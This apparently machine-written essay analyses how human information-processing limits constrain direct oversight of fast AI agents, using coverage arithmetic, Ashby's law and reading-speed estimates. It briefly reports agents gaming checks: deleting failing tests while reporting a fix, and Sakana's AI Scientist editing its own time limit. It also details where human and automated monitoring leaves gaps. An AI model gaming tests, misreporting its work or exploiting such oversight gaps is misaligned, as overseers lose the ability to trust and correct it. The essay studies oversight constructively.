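# Human Information-Processing Limits and the Direct Oversight of Fast AI Agents

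## What direct oversight of an AI agent involves

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions through tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a payment service. An action, which programmers also call a tool call, is one use of a tool, such as running a command, editing a file or sending a message. An agent changes the file or sends the payment itself, whereas a chatbot answers a question and leaves the person to act on the answer.

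Direct oversight means that a person examines an agent's actions or outputs and can stop, change or reverse them. This reviewer may be the user who set the task, an operator, an auditor or a fellow engineer. A developer may also test a model for months before release, and a program may block dangerous commands automatically, but these safeguards are indirect because no person looks at what a particular agent did on a particular occasion.

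Lawmakers rely heavily on direct oversight. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the European Union's AI Act mandates human oversight as a primary means of reducing risk, and expects overseers to be able to notice anomalies, interpret outputs, intervene and override. They also explain that testing beforehand cannot replace this oversight, because developers build agents to handle situations that nobody has listed in advance, which makes it impossible to list all the ways they could fail.

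### One task from goal to record

An agent consists of a language model and a layer of ordinary software around it. The model produces text, which may include a request to use a tool. The software runs the tool and returns the result to the model, and this cycle repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code, illustrates the cycle in its developer documentation with the user request "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". Tests are short programs that check whether other code works correctly, and auth.ts, judging by its name, is the file that handles logging in.

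This goal does not specify a method. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives a typical plan for such a request: run the tests, read the errors, find the relevant files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. In the repair job, the agent takes four passes of the cycle. In the first, it runs the tests, and three fail. In the second, it reads auth.ts and its test file. In the third, it edits auth.ts and runs the tests again, and all three pass. In the fourth, it takes no action and only tells the user that the bug is fixed. The job takes five actions in total: two test runs, two file reads and one edit.

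The software keeps a record as it works. The record starts with the session details, then has an entry for each action and another for its result, and ends with the final message and the cost. Five actions produce about a dozen entries. Bigger jobs produce much longer records, since reorganising login code and updating its tests can take dozens of actions, according to Anthropic. Claude Code writes every message, tool use and result to a plain-text log on the user's computer, and it saves a copy of each file before changing it.

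An agent may not do what the user wanted. Passi and Singh (2026) call this difference the "goal-plan-execution gap" in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer for the research institute Data & Society. The model may misread the goal when it forms a plan, or the plan may go wrong once tools return errors. An agent asked to make three tests pass could delete the checks that failed, and its closing message might be identical to one reporting a real fix. Passi and Singh cite a real case of this general type. In 2024 the company Sakana AI tested its "AI Scientist", a system for automating research, with a time limit on each experiment. When experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have made the experiments run faster. Someone who read only the results could easily have missed this.

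### Before, during and after the work

Passi and Singh divide oversight by timing into steering before the agent starts, real-time monitoring while it runs, and post-hoc auditing after it finishes.

Steering includes both limits and instructions. In the repair job, the user could let the agent run the test command freely, forbid it to use the web, and cap the number of passes. A cap of two would have stopped it after it read the files and before it edited anything. The software enforces such limits whatever the model produces, but Anthropic warns that spending can exceed a spending cap because the software checks it only after each response arrives. A written instruction is weaker because it is just one more piece of text for the model to take into account. It can also be lost in a long session. When the conversation outgrows the model's capacity, Claude Code replaces the older parts with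 a summary, which can omit detailed instructions from the beginning. Anthropic therefore advises users to put lasting rules in a separate file.

Steering only partly fits the definition of direct oversight, since much of it happens before there is any action to examine. The clearest fit is Claude Code's Plan mode, in which the agent proposes a plan and does not edit the source files until the user has read it. Otherwise, steering matters to the reviewer mainly because it determines what the agent can do and which of its actions a person will see.

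While the agent works, the user can watch its actions appear on the screen, answer its requests for permission, and interrupt it. In Claude Code, pressing the Escape key cancels the running action immediately. The user can also type a correction without stopping the agent, but the model receives the message only after the current actions finish. Passi and Singh consider monitoring harder than auditing, because the reviewer has to find and interpret the same material as an auditor while the agent keeps acting and may revise its plan.

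An auditor doesn't have that time limit, and can check the output and then reconstruct from the log how the agent arrived at it. The difficulty is the length of the log. Passi and Singh describe a trial in which Magentic-One, a team of five cooperating agents, was asked which two of the American cities where presidents were born lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer this one trivia question, and the log ran to 7,230 words, roughly the length of a research paper. Passi and Singh advise against relying on the model's own explanations of its steps as a shortcut, since these are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

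### In, on and out of the loop

Other terms describe where the person stands in relation to the action. The best known, "human in the loop", has a loose sense and a strict one. Mitchell and colleagues use the loose sense, which covers any arrangement where people give feedback, validate outputs, make decisions or label data. They trace it to aviation, where the operator has to prevent accidents; autonomous weapons, where a person authorises consequential acts; and machine learning, where people's responses become training data.

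In the strict sense, a human is in the loop when an action waits for a person's decision. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) makes this a component of software design, a checkpoint where execution pauses until a person gives permission, clarification or some other input. The strict sense is more useful than a looser one for questions of control, because anyone can test whether it holds by checking whether the action goes ahead when the person does not answer.

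Claude Code's Manual mode, for example, shows the user an approval prompt before every file edit and every command. In the repair job, the user would see three prompts, two for the test runs and one for the edit. If the user had approved the test command in advance, only the prompt for the edit would appear.

A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and may intervene. Claude Code's Auto mode works this way for a user who stays at the screen. An automated check (a program or AI model that allows, blocks or flags actions without a person) reviews most actions in the background and blocks risky ones instead of asking the user. The user can still press Escape to intervene. According to Anthropic, interactive terminal sessions in recent versions start in Auto mode by default.

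The human is out of the loop when nobody can intervene while the agent works. For example, a company might run an agent overnight in the automated system that builds and tests its software, using a mode that skips permission requests. Anthropic recommends that mode only for isolated environments. Somebody may read the log the next morning, but that is auditing, because the actions are already complete.

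A person's position depends on what they are doing as well as on the software setting. A user in Auto mode who goes to lunch moves from on the loop to out of it, even though the setting stays the same.

At the companies that build agents, long stretches of work without human help are now common. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed on their own 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. By mid-October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth were running at least sixteen, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI's researchers are unusually heavy users. Across all of Claude Code, Anthropic found that the median stretch of work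 lasted only about 45 seconds, although the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

### Coverage, detection and the power to change the outcome

Saying that a person reviews an agent's work can mean several things, and three quantities are especially easy to confuse. Coverage is the share of the agent's actions or outputs that a person examines. Detection probability is the chance that a reviewer who examines a faulty action recognises the fault. The third quantity, which has no settled name, is the share of recognised faults that the reviewer still has the time and authority to stop or undo.

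Write *c* for coverage, *d* for detection probability and *r* for the share of recognised faults that the reviewer can still correct. If the reviewer has no hint as to which actions are faulty, the expected share of faults that the reviewer corrects is

*c* × *d* × *r*

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions and 10 of them are faulty. A reviewer examines 200 of the actions (*c* = 0.2), recognises 70% of the faults among them (*d* = 0.7), and corrects half of those in time (*r* = 0.5). On average, the reviewer examines two of the ten faults, recognises 1.4 and corrects 0.7. If the reviewer examined all 1,000 actions and the other two values stayed the same, they would correct 3.5 faults on average and leave 6.5 uncorrected.

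In practice, the other values are unlikely to stay constant. A reviewer who takes on 400 actions in the same working hours has half as long for each, and if this cuts detection from 0.7 to 0.35, the reviewer will catch no more faulty actions than before. The formula also needs adjusting when the reviewer targets particular actions, such as all payments above a certain sum. In that case, *c* should be the share of faulty actions that the reviewer examines, which may be much higher or lower than the share of all actions examined.

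At Anthropic, software checks far more of what AI agents do than people do. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports the company's figures for August 2026, when about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before execution, analysing more than a billion agent decisions over the month and blocking about one in 47,000. A separate system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 cases a week reached a person.

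That makes about 220 cases in the month. Even if each contained a thousand decisions, which is a guess, people would have examined at most one decision in 4,500 this way. They must have examined more overall, because the engineers who started the agents presumably read some of their work, which the published numbers don't include. Still, software can monitor all of the agents' work while people examine very little of it.

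Detection depends on what the reviewer looks at and how well they know the task. In the repair job, a reviewer who reads the edit line by line can catch a bad fix that the closing message would not reveal. In the biology laboratory where Passi and Singh did their fieldwork, researchers' expertise helped them find that an agent had reached acceptable numbers by an unacceptable method.

Whether a reviewer can change the outcome depends largely on where the action took effect. Claude Code can restore a file from the copy it saved, so a reviewer who spots a bad edit an hour late has probably lost only an hour. It cannot restore a remote database or withdraw a change to a live service, so even a minute's delay may be too long in those cases. A reviewer can also have enough time but lack the authority to act. Passi and Singh urge organisations to specify who may halt an agent, revoke its credentials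 (the passwords and keys that give it access), demand a rerun or contest a result. An employee who has to find a manager before stopping an agent will correct few fast-moving faults, however good they are at recognising them.

Passi and Singh make a similar division from a practical angle. They hold that effective oversight requires adequate knowledge of the system, sufficient observation of its actions, meaningful control over it and timely intervention, and that intervention depends on the other three. Observation roughly corresponds to coverage, knowledge to detection, and control and intervention to whether the reviewer can still change anything. They complain that builders of the agents they studied concentrate on intervention, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done. A pause button can raise *r* in the formula but not *c*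 or *d*, and a reviewer who has not noticed the fault has no reason to press it.

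## The argument that limited capacity limits control

The share of agents' actions that a reviewer can check depends on the number of actions as well as the reviewer's effort. One person can examine all five actions of the repair job, but not thousands of actions a day. Several writers on AI governance infer from this that human control must weaken as agents become faster and more numerous. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, finds that effective oversight is difficult when agents operate at superhuman speed and scale. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for governing agents inside companies, cites practitioners who go further and say that human review collapses under those conditions.

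The argument runs as follows:

1. Controlling something requires information about it.
2. A person can handle information only at a limited rate.
3. Agents produce decisions at a rate that grows with their speed and their number.
4. Direct oversight must therefore leave a growing share of those decisions unexamined.

The argument becomes alarming only with a further step, which often goes unstated: that people do not control what they have not examined.

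### Forty agents and one reviewer

Suppose a company runs 40 agents and each takes 60 actions an hour. In an eight-hour day they take 40 × 60 × 8 = 19,200 actions. One reviewer spends 30 seconds on each action, which is quick for anything longer than a simple command. Working eight hours without a break, the reviewer examines 960 actions, or 5% of the total.

The length of the working day makes no difference, because the agents and the reviewer work the same hours. For one reviewer,

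coverage = 3,600 ÷ (agents × actions per hour × seconds per review)

up to a maximum of 100%. At these rates, one person can fully cover two agents. A third agent brings coverage down to 67%, and 80 agents would bring it down to 2.5%. Doubling the speed of the original 40 would have the same effect as doubling their number.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where errors are costly, expresses the limit as *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, where *V* is the number of outputs that need review, *L* is the time a proper review takes, and *C* is the reviewer time available. Reviewing the 40 agents' actions would take 160 hours a day, and the company has eight hours of reviewer time. It could hire 19 more reviewers or switch off 38 agents. If it did neither, its one reviewer would have to review each action in a second and a half to keep up.

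Patent offices offer some evidence about hurried review. When a patent examiner is promoted, the office gives them fewer hours for each application. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research finding that examiners then search less and grant more patents, which are less likely to be valid on average. Examiners still have hours per application, so this evidence supports the claim that less time makes review worse, but it doesn't show how much worse review would be at a second and a half.

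*Flow-by-Flow* expects such overloads to last when people remain accountable for errors, review capacity grows more slowly than AI output, and anyone can submit work. The last condition fits a public software project better than this company, which chooses how many agents to run. The company's difficulty is cost, because twenty reviewers for 40 agents might wipe out the savings that led it to use agents. *Regulating AI Agents* warns that the cost of effective oversight can undermine agents' main selling point, their autonomy.

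*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, uses the term "oversight saturation" for the failure that occurs when agents act faster and at greater scale than their overseers can follow. The report is concerned with both the backlog and the effect on reviewers, who begin to trust the output too much, approve requests by reflex, and eventually lose the skills they need to judge the work. This can happen long before a fault gets through, so a clean record does not prove that a company's reviewers are coping.

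Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer and tracking signs of strain, such as how long items have been waiting, how long reviewers spend on each one, and what share of planted errors they catch. When the load exceeds the maximum, the company should slow the agents, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. The 40 agents would use up a daily maximum of 960 reviews in 24 minutes.

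### The law of requisite variety

The coverage calculation treats every action alike. A more general limit comes from cybernetics, the study of regulation in machines and living things. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby called it the law of requisite variety. Variety is the number of different states something can take. A regulator is anything that keeps an outcome within acceptable bounds despite disturbances, such as a thermostat controlling the temperature of a water bath.

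Ashby introduces the law with a game. One player represents the disturbances and picks a row of the table below. The other player, the regulator, sees this choice and then picks a column. The letter where the row and column meet is the outcome, and the regulator wants it to be *a* every time.

| Disturbance | Response α | Response β | Response γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
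| 3 | c | b | a |

With all three responses available, the regulator can always get *a* by answering disturbance 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. Without γ, it can still get *a* against 1 and 2 but has to accept *b* or *c* against 3. With only α, the other player alone decides the outcome.

Counting explains why. No letter appears twice in a column, so a regulator who wants to repeat an outcome against a new disturbance has to switch to a new response. Three responses can therefore produce the same outcome against at most three disturbances. In general, the number of different outcomes cannot fall below the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. If *V* stands for the logarithm of each number, the division becomes a subtraction:

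*V*(outcomes) ≥ *V*(disturbances) − *V*(regulator)

Logarithms to base 2 give the result in bits. For the game with two responses, the minimum is 1.58 − 1 = 0.58 bits, which corresponds to one and a half outcomes. The number of outcomes must be whole, so the regulator cannot reduce it below two.

This form of the law assumes that one response never produces the same outcome against two different disturbances. Ashby relaxes this by letting a response produce the same outcome against up to *k* disturbances, which lowers the minimum by log *k*. With eight disturbances, two responses and *k* = 4, the minimum is 3 − 2 − 1 = 0 bits, so two responses may be enough to hold the outcome constant. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry on the Principia Cybernetica website, gives the example of a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its random movement, yet finds food and avoids poison in a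 complicated environment.

The game also lets the regulator see each disturbance before responding. Having many responses helps little if the regulator cannot see what it faces, so Ashby gives a second version of the law, in which a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication. This version is more relevant to oversight. A reviewer answering an approval prompt can allow or refuse, which is often enough for a single action, but it is hard to determine which response the action calls for.

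Ashby used his law of requisite variety to argue that Hitler's control over Germany, however total it seemed, amounted to no more regulation than one man could provide, though he left the claim to be tested later. But a dictator governs through officials, whose range of possible responses adds to his own. Colleagues and software similarly add to a reviewer's range.

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026), a paper on the records needed to show that agents comply with the law, is more careful. It argues that a single audit is the wrong kind of safeguard for a fleet of agents, because the audit happens once while the agents keep producing new behaviour, but it calls this argument "an application, not an information-theoretic proof". The same caution seems right for the 40 agents, because nobody has counted the different disturbances they could cause, so there is no number to put into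 the inequality.

### The data-rate theorem

Engineers have a more precise result for systems in which errors grow over time. For example, a controller may have to keep a cart near a mark on the floor while receiving the cart's position only through short messages. Any error in the position doubles at each step, and random jolts add another centimetre of uncertainty.

Suppose the controller knows the position to within 1 centimetre. One step later the uncertainty is 2 + 1 = 3 centimetres. A message specifying which third of this range the cart is in brings the uncertainty back to 1 centimetre, and the controller can repeat this indefinitely. Such a message has three possible values, so it carries 1.58 bits. A one-bit message only halves the range, so the uncertainty grows from 1 centimetre to 1.5, then 2, then 2.5, and so on without limit. The controller therefore needs more than one bit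 per step.

The data-rate theorem generalises the example. Engineers describe a linear system (one in which effects are proportional to their causes) as a set of modes, which are patterns of error that each grow or shrink by a fixed factor λ at every step. A mode is unstable if the size of λ is greater than 1. Dubnov (2026), in *Action-Directed Information for Distributed Control and Agentic Interaction*, gives the standard condition for the feedback rate *R*, in bits per step:

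*R* > Σ log₂|λ|, summed over the unstable modes

The cart has one unstable mode with λ = 2, and log₂ 2 = 1. Modes in which errors shrink add nothing to the sum.

*Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) reports that researchers first proved the theorem for linear systems without noise and later found similar results for noisy ones. According to *LQG Control with Minimum Directed Information* (2015), noise does not change the minimum data rate for keeping errors bounded, but it affects the rate needed to keep them below a chosen size. With two-bit messages, for example, the controller could hold the uncertainty in the cart's position to half a centimetre.

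The theorem implies that an agent's need for oversight depends more on how fast its errors grow than on how many actions it takes. If an agent crops 10,000 unrelated photographs, a bad crop spoils one picture, and a reviewer can fix it as easily in the evening as at noon. A second agent might take far fewer actions but write software by copying patterns from its own earlier files, so that the number of files with a particular mistake doubles every hour. One bad file would become 256 after eight hours, so the second agent needs earlier review.

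Speed still matters when errors grow with each action. If the second agent works twice as fast, its mistakes double every half hour, and the minimum feedback rate rises from one bit an hour to two. The number of agents also matters if each has its own growing errors, because the minimum rate in the theorem is a sum over all unstable modes.

But these minimum rates are low. If each of the 40 agents had one error that doubled with every action, the theorem would require just over 40 bits a minute, or about 0.7 bits a second. A common estimate is that a person can process around 10 bits a second while performing a task, so by this measure one reviewer would have plenty of capacity.

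The comparison overstates what the reviewer can do, because the theorem assumes that an encoder, a device that measures the system, sends only the bits the controller needs. An agent's log has no encoder. Mitchell and colleagues describe the details an overseer has to follow as dense, lengthy, quickly generated and spread across components that can change or disappear. The reviewer may have to read for 30 seconds to extract one bit, whether the action is acceptable. The coverage calculation includes that reading time but the theorem doesn't, which is why the same job looks so different under the two.

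Dubnov similarly distinguishes between the information a message could carry, the information that actually affects the receiver's action, and the rate at which uncertainty grows. A full log on the screen might contain a lot of information, almost none of which affects what the receiver does. Dubnov also warns that the theorem's threshold does not automatically apply to nonlinear systems, and that a machine can remain predictable while following the wrong path. An agent that steadily completes the wrong task would be an example. The theorem is therefore a guide to which errors need quick attention, but it should not be used to calculate how many agents a person can oversee.

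### Testing the premises

The claim that control requires information has a clear exception for barriers that block an action outright. Ashby contrasts a tortoise, whose shell stops many kinds of blows, with a fencer, who has to watch the opponent and parry each thrust. An agent without access to the payment system cannot send a payment, so no one has to watch for attempts. But such a barrier also stops useful work. A company that wants an agent to pay invoices has to give it access, and then needs to know which invoices it pays.

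Summaries offer a way around the limit on how fast people can review work. If software condenses an hour of one agent's work into a paragraph that takes 90 seconds to read, a reviewer can read 40 paragraphs an hour and keep up with all 40 agents. Whether this helps depends on what the summaries leave out. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, points out that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a single command. A summary can hide such an error, just as the closing message in the repair job could hide a bad fix.

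Counting decisions also exaggerates the problem, because most actions can do little harm. Reading a file changes nothing, and the user can undo most edits. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of agent actions appear irreversible. If that share held for the 40 agents, about 154 of their 19,200 actions would be irreversible, and the reviewer could examine all of them in 77 minutes. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* supports selective review with examples from laboratory work, where people were most useful when an agent had to decide whether to stop a procedure or when equipment had failed.

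I think this is the most damaging objection to the argument, but it holds only if something can pick out the 154 actions from the other 19,046. A person who spends 30 seconds on each action cannot do that. If an automated check does the sorting, the reviewer sees only what the check selects. Reversible actions can also cause harm in combination, as when an agent makes a long series of small edits that each look reasonable.

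Many actions also repeat one another. Ashby observes that the disturbances facing the regulator of a very large system may be less varied than they seem, because they are not independent. If the regulator's capacity is fixed and its standards cannot drop, he thinks its only hope is to find such a constraint. If 12,000 of the day's actions run the same test command, one decision about that command could cover them all, and the reviewer would then have time to check about 13% of the other 7,200. But the same test command can have different effects, because it runs whatever the test files contain, and the agent may have rewritten those files since the reviewer approved the command.

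Finally, an overseer may care about only a few outcomes. A thermostat keeps a water bath between 36 and 37 degrees by responding only to the temperature, whether a cold draught or a cold flask caused the change. A manager could likewise monitor the agents' total spending, the number of customer complaints and whether the website is running, without reading any of the agents' commands.

This works when the outcome is measurable and a warning comes in time. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* lists three conditions for a legal requirement: it must be measurable, some channel must sense it, and the reading must feed a decision rule that leads to an intervention. Spending meets these conditions easily, but a false statement in a contract may not affect any measurement until the other party sues. And if an agent asks only after it has done something irreversible, the person receives what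 *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls notification rather than control.

### What follows from limited capacity

Despite these objections, people will personally examine a shrinking share of what agents do unless reviewer time grows as fast as the number of actions. Grouping similar actions or reading summaries can raise the share counted as reviewed, but the reviewer then examines a category or a description instead of each action.

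It does not follow that unexamined actions are uncontrolled. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes a similar point about the gap between what AI systems can do and society's means of controlling them. A widening gap does not by itself show that control is inadequate, because existing safeguards may still have a margin, and a constant gap may already be unsafe. Examining 5% of actions could be ample for agents that crop photographs, while examining 50% could be far too little for agents that transfer money.

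Control over the 18,240 actions that the reviewer never sees has to come from barriers, automated checks or measurements of outcomes. *The CASE Framework* favours having machines absorb the variety while people set boundaries and answer for the consequences. This is consistent with Ashby's law, since software counts towards the regulator's variety. But the software also makes mistakes, and people need information about those too. If an automated check misjudged one in every thousand of the unseen actions, it would make about 18 wrong decisions a day that the reviewer would not see.

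## How much information a person can process

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that people make choices that affect a task at a rate of about 10 bits a second. The estimate draws on measurements of typing, reading, video games, memory contests and laboratory tasks from most of the past century. By contrast, the paper estimates that the senses take in about a billion bits a second.

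### Measuring behaviour in bits

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Twenty such answers can single out one of 2²⁰, or about a million, possibilities, which is why good players often win at Twenty Questions. An outcome with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits, so rare outcomes carry more. The average over all outcomes is the entropy:

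*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

For behaviour, the outcomes are the things a person might do next. Much of this variation has nothing to do with the task, so Zheng and Meister subtract it:

*I* = *H*(*A*) − *H*(*A*|*C*)

Here *A* is the person's action and *C* is the context, which includes the task and everything the person has done so far. *H*(*A*|*C*) is the uncertainty about the action that remains for an observer who knows the context. Dividing *I* by the time taken gives a rate in bits per second. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved that every communication channel has a maximum for this rate, as *Form and Function in Information for Visual Perception* explains.

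Take a fast typist who copies a manuscript at 120 words a minute. At five characters a word, that is ten keystrokes a second. If the typist used 32 keys equally often, each keystroke would carry 5 bits and the rate would be 50 bits a second. But English is predictable, and most readers could finish a word that broke off at "keyboa". Shannon estimated that English text carries only about 1 bit per character, so the calculation becomes

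2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

Meister told the neuroscience news site The Transmitter that such a typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, which matches 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

The calculation assumes no typing errors, so an observer with the manuscript could predict every keystroke, and *H*(*A*|*C*) is zero. It also ignores whether a keystroke lasts 91 or 92 milliseconds, because the text is the same either way. For a pianist, the timing and force of a keystroke would count. The number of bits therefore depends on how the researcher defines the task.

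### Choices, judgements and memory

In 1952 the psychologist William Hick asked people to press the key that matched whichever of two to ten lamps lit up. Their reaction time rose with the logarithm of the number of lamps, so going from two lamps to four added as much time as going from four to eight. Ray Hyman expressed the relationship in bits the following year, and it became known as the Hick-Hyman law:

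*T* = *a* + *b* × *H*

*T* is the average reaction time, *a* is a fixed time for seeing the lamp and moving the finger, and *b* is the extra time per bit. With *n* equally likely lamps, *H* is log₂ *n*. Zheng and Meister give the rate in these experiments as about 5 bits a second, which makes *b* about 0.2 seconds per bit. If *a* were also 0.2 seconds, people would take an average of 0.4 seconds with two lamps, 0.6 with four and 0.8 with eight.

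Paul Fitts applied the approach to movement by measuring the difficulty of hitting a target in bits. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* reports that he, like Hick, found a fairly constant rate across easy and hard versions of the task. Fitts's practised participants reached 10 to 12 bits a second in short bursts. People pointing with an ordinary mouse reached about 5 to 6 in *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*.

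The time per bit varies between tasks, however. In *Human information processing in complex networks*, Lynn, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2019) showed people sequences of 1,500 patterns and asked them to press the matching keys. Each extra bit of surprise added only 32 milliseconds to their response time, about a sixth of the time per bit in the lamp experiments. The surprise came from hidden rules about which pattern could follow which, and most participants had learned those rules only roughly. The information in a sequence can therefore differ from the information a person perceives in it.

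George Miller's 1956 paper on the number seven dealt with a different limit, which applies to absolute judgements. In an absolute judgement, a person identifies something without another example to compare it with, such as when saying which of several loudness levels a single tone has. According to *Form and Function in Information for Visual Perception*, people's capacity in such tasks averages about 2.5 bits, enough to tell apart about six categories. A reviewer who grades the risk of each action from 1 to 10 is making a similar judgement, but ten grades would need 3.3 bits, so the reviewer would probably not use all ten consistently.

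*Artificial Stupidity* gives the popular version of Miller's result on memory, that people can hold seven items, plus or minus two, in working memory (which keeps material available while a person uses it). Nelson Cowan later argued for a limit of about four when people cannot rehearse or group the items. A reviewer judging one edit may already need to remember four items: the user's instruction, the old code, the new code and the test that should pass.

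### From memory contests to conversation

These are some of the rates that Zheng and Meister report:

| Activity | Basis of the estimate | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 digits in five minutes | 4.9 |
| Typing English | 120 words a minute | 10 |
| Memorising a Rubik's cube | 2⁶⁵ arrangements in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorising a pack of cards | 2²²⁶ possible orders in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
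| Reading English | 7 to 9 letters per glance | 28–45 |
| Recognising drawings | usually two objects in half a second | 30–50 |
| Speaking | recordings in 17 languages | 39 |

The cube figure comes from a contest in which players study the cube and then solve it blindfolded. The figure helps rule out slow fingers as the cause of the limit, because players take in the cube at about the same rate before they start solving it.

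The rates in the table differ by a factor of ten, so 10 bits a second is best read as an order of magnitude. The high figures for language are also overstated. The speech estimate of 39 bits a second, for example, leaves out much of the context that makes words predictable. "Protein" is a fairly rare word, but it is unsurprising in a sentence about the benefits of eating fish. *From "um" to "yeah"* (Bergey and DeDeo, 2024) used a language model to estimate how surprising each word in recorded English conversations was, given roughly the previous half minute of talk. The average was about 4 bits a word and 13 bits a second across nearly 55,000 uninterrupted runs of twelve words.

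That estimate is probably too high if people predict conversation better than the model does, and too low if they predict it worse. Bergey and DeDeo also stress that it is an average for casual talk and that some seconds of speech carry much more information.

The reading estimate also looks too high. It assumes that a reader takes in 7 to 9 letters every 200 to 250 milliseconds, or 336 to 540 words a minute at five letters a word. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites a meta-analysis that puts silent reading of non-fiction at 238 words a minute, which is about 20 letters, and so about 20 bits, a second.

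### One decision at a time

People can see and hear many things at once, but they seem to make decisions one after another. The standard evidence is an experiment in which people do two quick tasks, such as pressing a key to report whether a tone is high or low and another key to report which letter is on a screen. When the letter appears soon after the tone, people respond to the letter more slowly. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period.

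Suppose each decision takes 0.2 seconds and the letter appears 0.05 seconds after the tone. The decision about the letter cannot start until the decision about the tone ends, so it is delayed by 0.15 seconds. If the letter appears 0.5 seconds after the tone, there is no delay.

Zheng and Meister find the same pattern outside the laboratory. A guest at a party follows one conversation and loses the others, and even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time. The brain appears to have enough nerve cells to do more at once, since a realistic simulation of a simple decision needs only about 2,000 and the brain has billions. Meister told Scientific American that the gap between the senses and behaviour would be smaller if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel, but he called the reason they cannot "a deep mystery".

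A reviewer with two agents on two screens is therefore switching between them, even if it feels like watching both. The second screen shows the reviewer more work but doesn't increase how much they can judge.

### The objection from unconscious movement

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, and Andrew Pruszynski object that the limit applies to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that Zheng and Meister had left out the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give a "vastly higher bit rate". For conscious tasks, he called their argument "pretty airtight".

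Zheng and Meister answer a related objection, that the brain absorbs rich visual detail unconsciously. In one experiment, the wiring of the visual cortex changed in kittens raised among vertical stripes. But the kittens had learned only that lines fall within a range of about 40 degrees instead of 180, which is log₂(180 ÷ 40), or about 2 bits of information. This answer does not address walking or balance.

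Jiang (2026) offers a better reply in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, explaining that the measure counts only choices that change the outcome of the task. Turning one face of a Rubik's cube takes fine control of grip, muscles and joints, but all of it serves the single choice to make that turn. On this account, people do choose slowly, as Zheng and Meister claim, even though the body handles more information, as Sauerbrei claims.

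Review is deliberate work, so it falls under the part of the claim that Sauerbrei accepts. Jiang points out that the measurements don't rule out a faster stream of plans or meanings that never reaches behaviour, and nobody has established its size. A reviewer might think faster than they can type, but only the resulting decision affects the agent.

### Reading speed against an agent's output

Words per minute are easier for a reviewer to use than bits. Suppose an agent writes 50 tokens (word fragments) a second, which would be an ordinary speed for a commercial language model. At three quarters of a word per token, a common rule of thumb for English, the agent writes 2,250 words a minute, more than nine times as fast as a person reads non-fiction.

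At that speed, an agent could produce about 1,700 words in 45 seconds, the median stretch of work in Claude Code, and a reviewer would need seven minutes to read them. In 45 minutes it could produce about 100,000 words, or seven hours of reading. Even if the agent spent half of its time waiting for tools to run, the reviewer would need more than four and a half minutes for each minute of the agent's work. The 7,230-word log of the presidents trivia question would take half an hour to read.

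Zheng and Meister note that speed readers can reach about 700 words a minute but understand less of what they read, and even that speed is less than a third of the assumed writing speed. Reading is also only the first part of review. The meta-analysis covers ordinary prose, and a reviewer who has to work out what a piece of code does will usually go more slowly than someone reading an article.

### What bits per second leave out

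Measured in bits, the same job looks trivial. Suppose 1% of an agent's actions are faulty and a reviewer correctly labels each action good or bad. The entropy of the labels is

−0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.08 bits per action

A rate of 10 bits a second gives the absurd result that the reviewer could label more than 120 actions a second, because the calculation, like the data-rate theorem, leaves out the work of reading and judging each action.

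Bergey and DeDeo recognise this gap between information and mental effort. "John threw out the trash" is easier to process than "John threw the trash out" because related words are closer together, yet the two sentences would carry the same number of bits if they were equally likely. In another of their examples, a teacher tells a student that they have failed an exam. After "you did so badly on this exam that your grade is", the letter F is almost certain and carries very little information, but many teachers would still pause to double-check it because a mistake would matter so much.

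The importance of a fact does not affect how many bits it carries either. If an agent misspells a word in a comment in 1% of its actions and deletes a customer database in another 1%, each event carries 6.6 bits. A reviewer who notices only the deletion has done far more good than one who notices only the misspelling. *Information Theory and Cognition* recounts that Shannon warned against applying his theory too freely. The theory is about the whole set of messages a source might send, whereas a person thinking about a message is concerned with that particular one.

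A low bit rate therefore does not show that a reviewer will miss the decisive fact. A reviewer who knows where to look may find it in seconds, though even reading every word does not ensure understanding.

### Expertise and chunking

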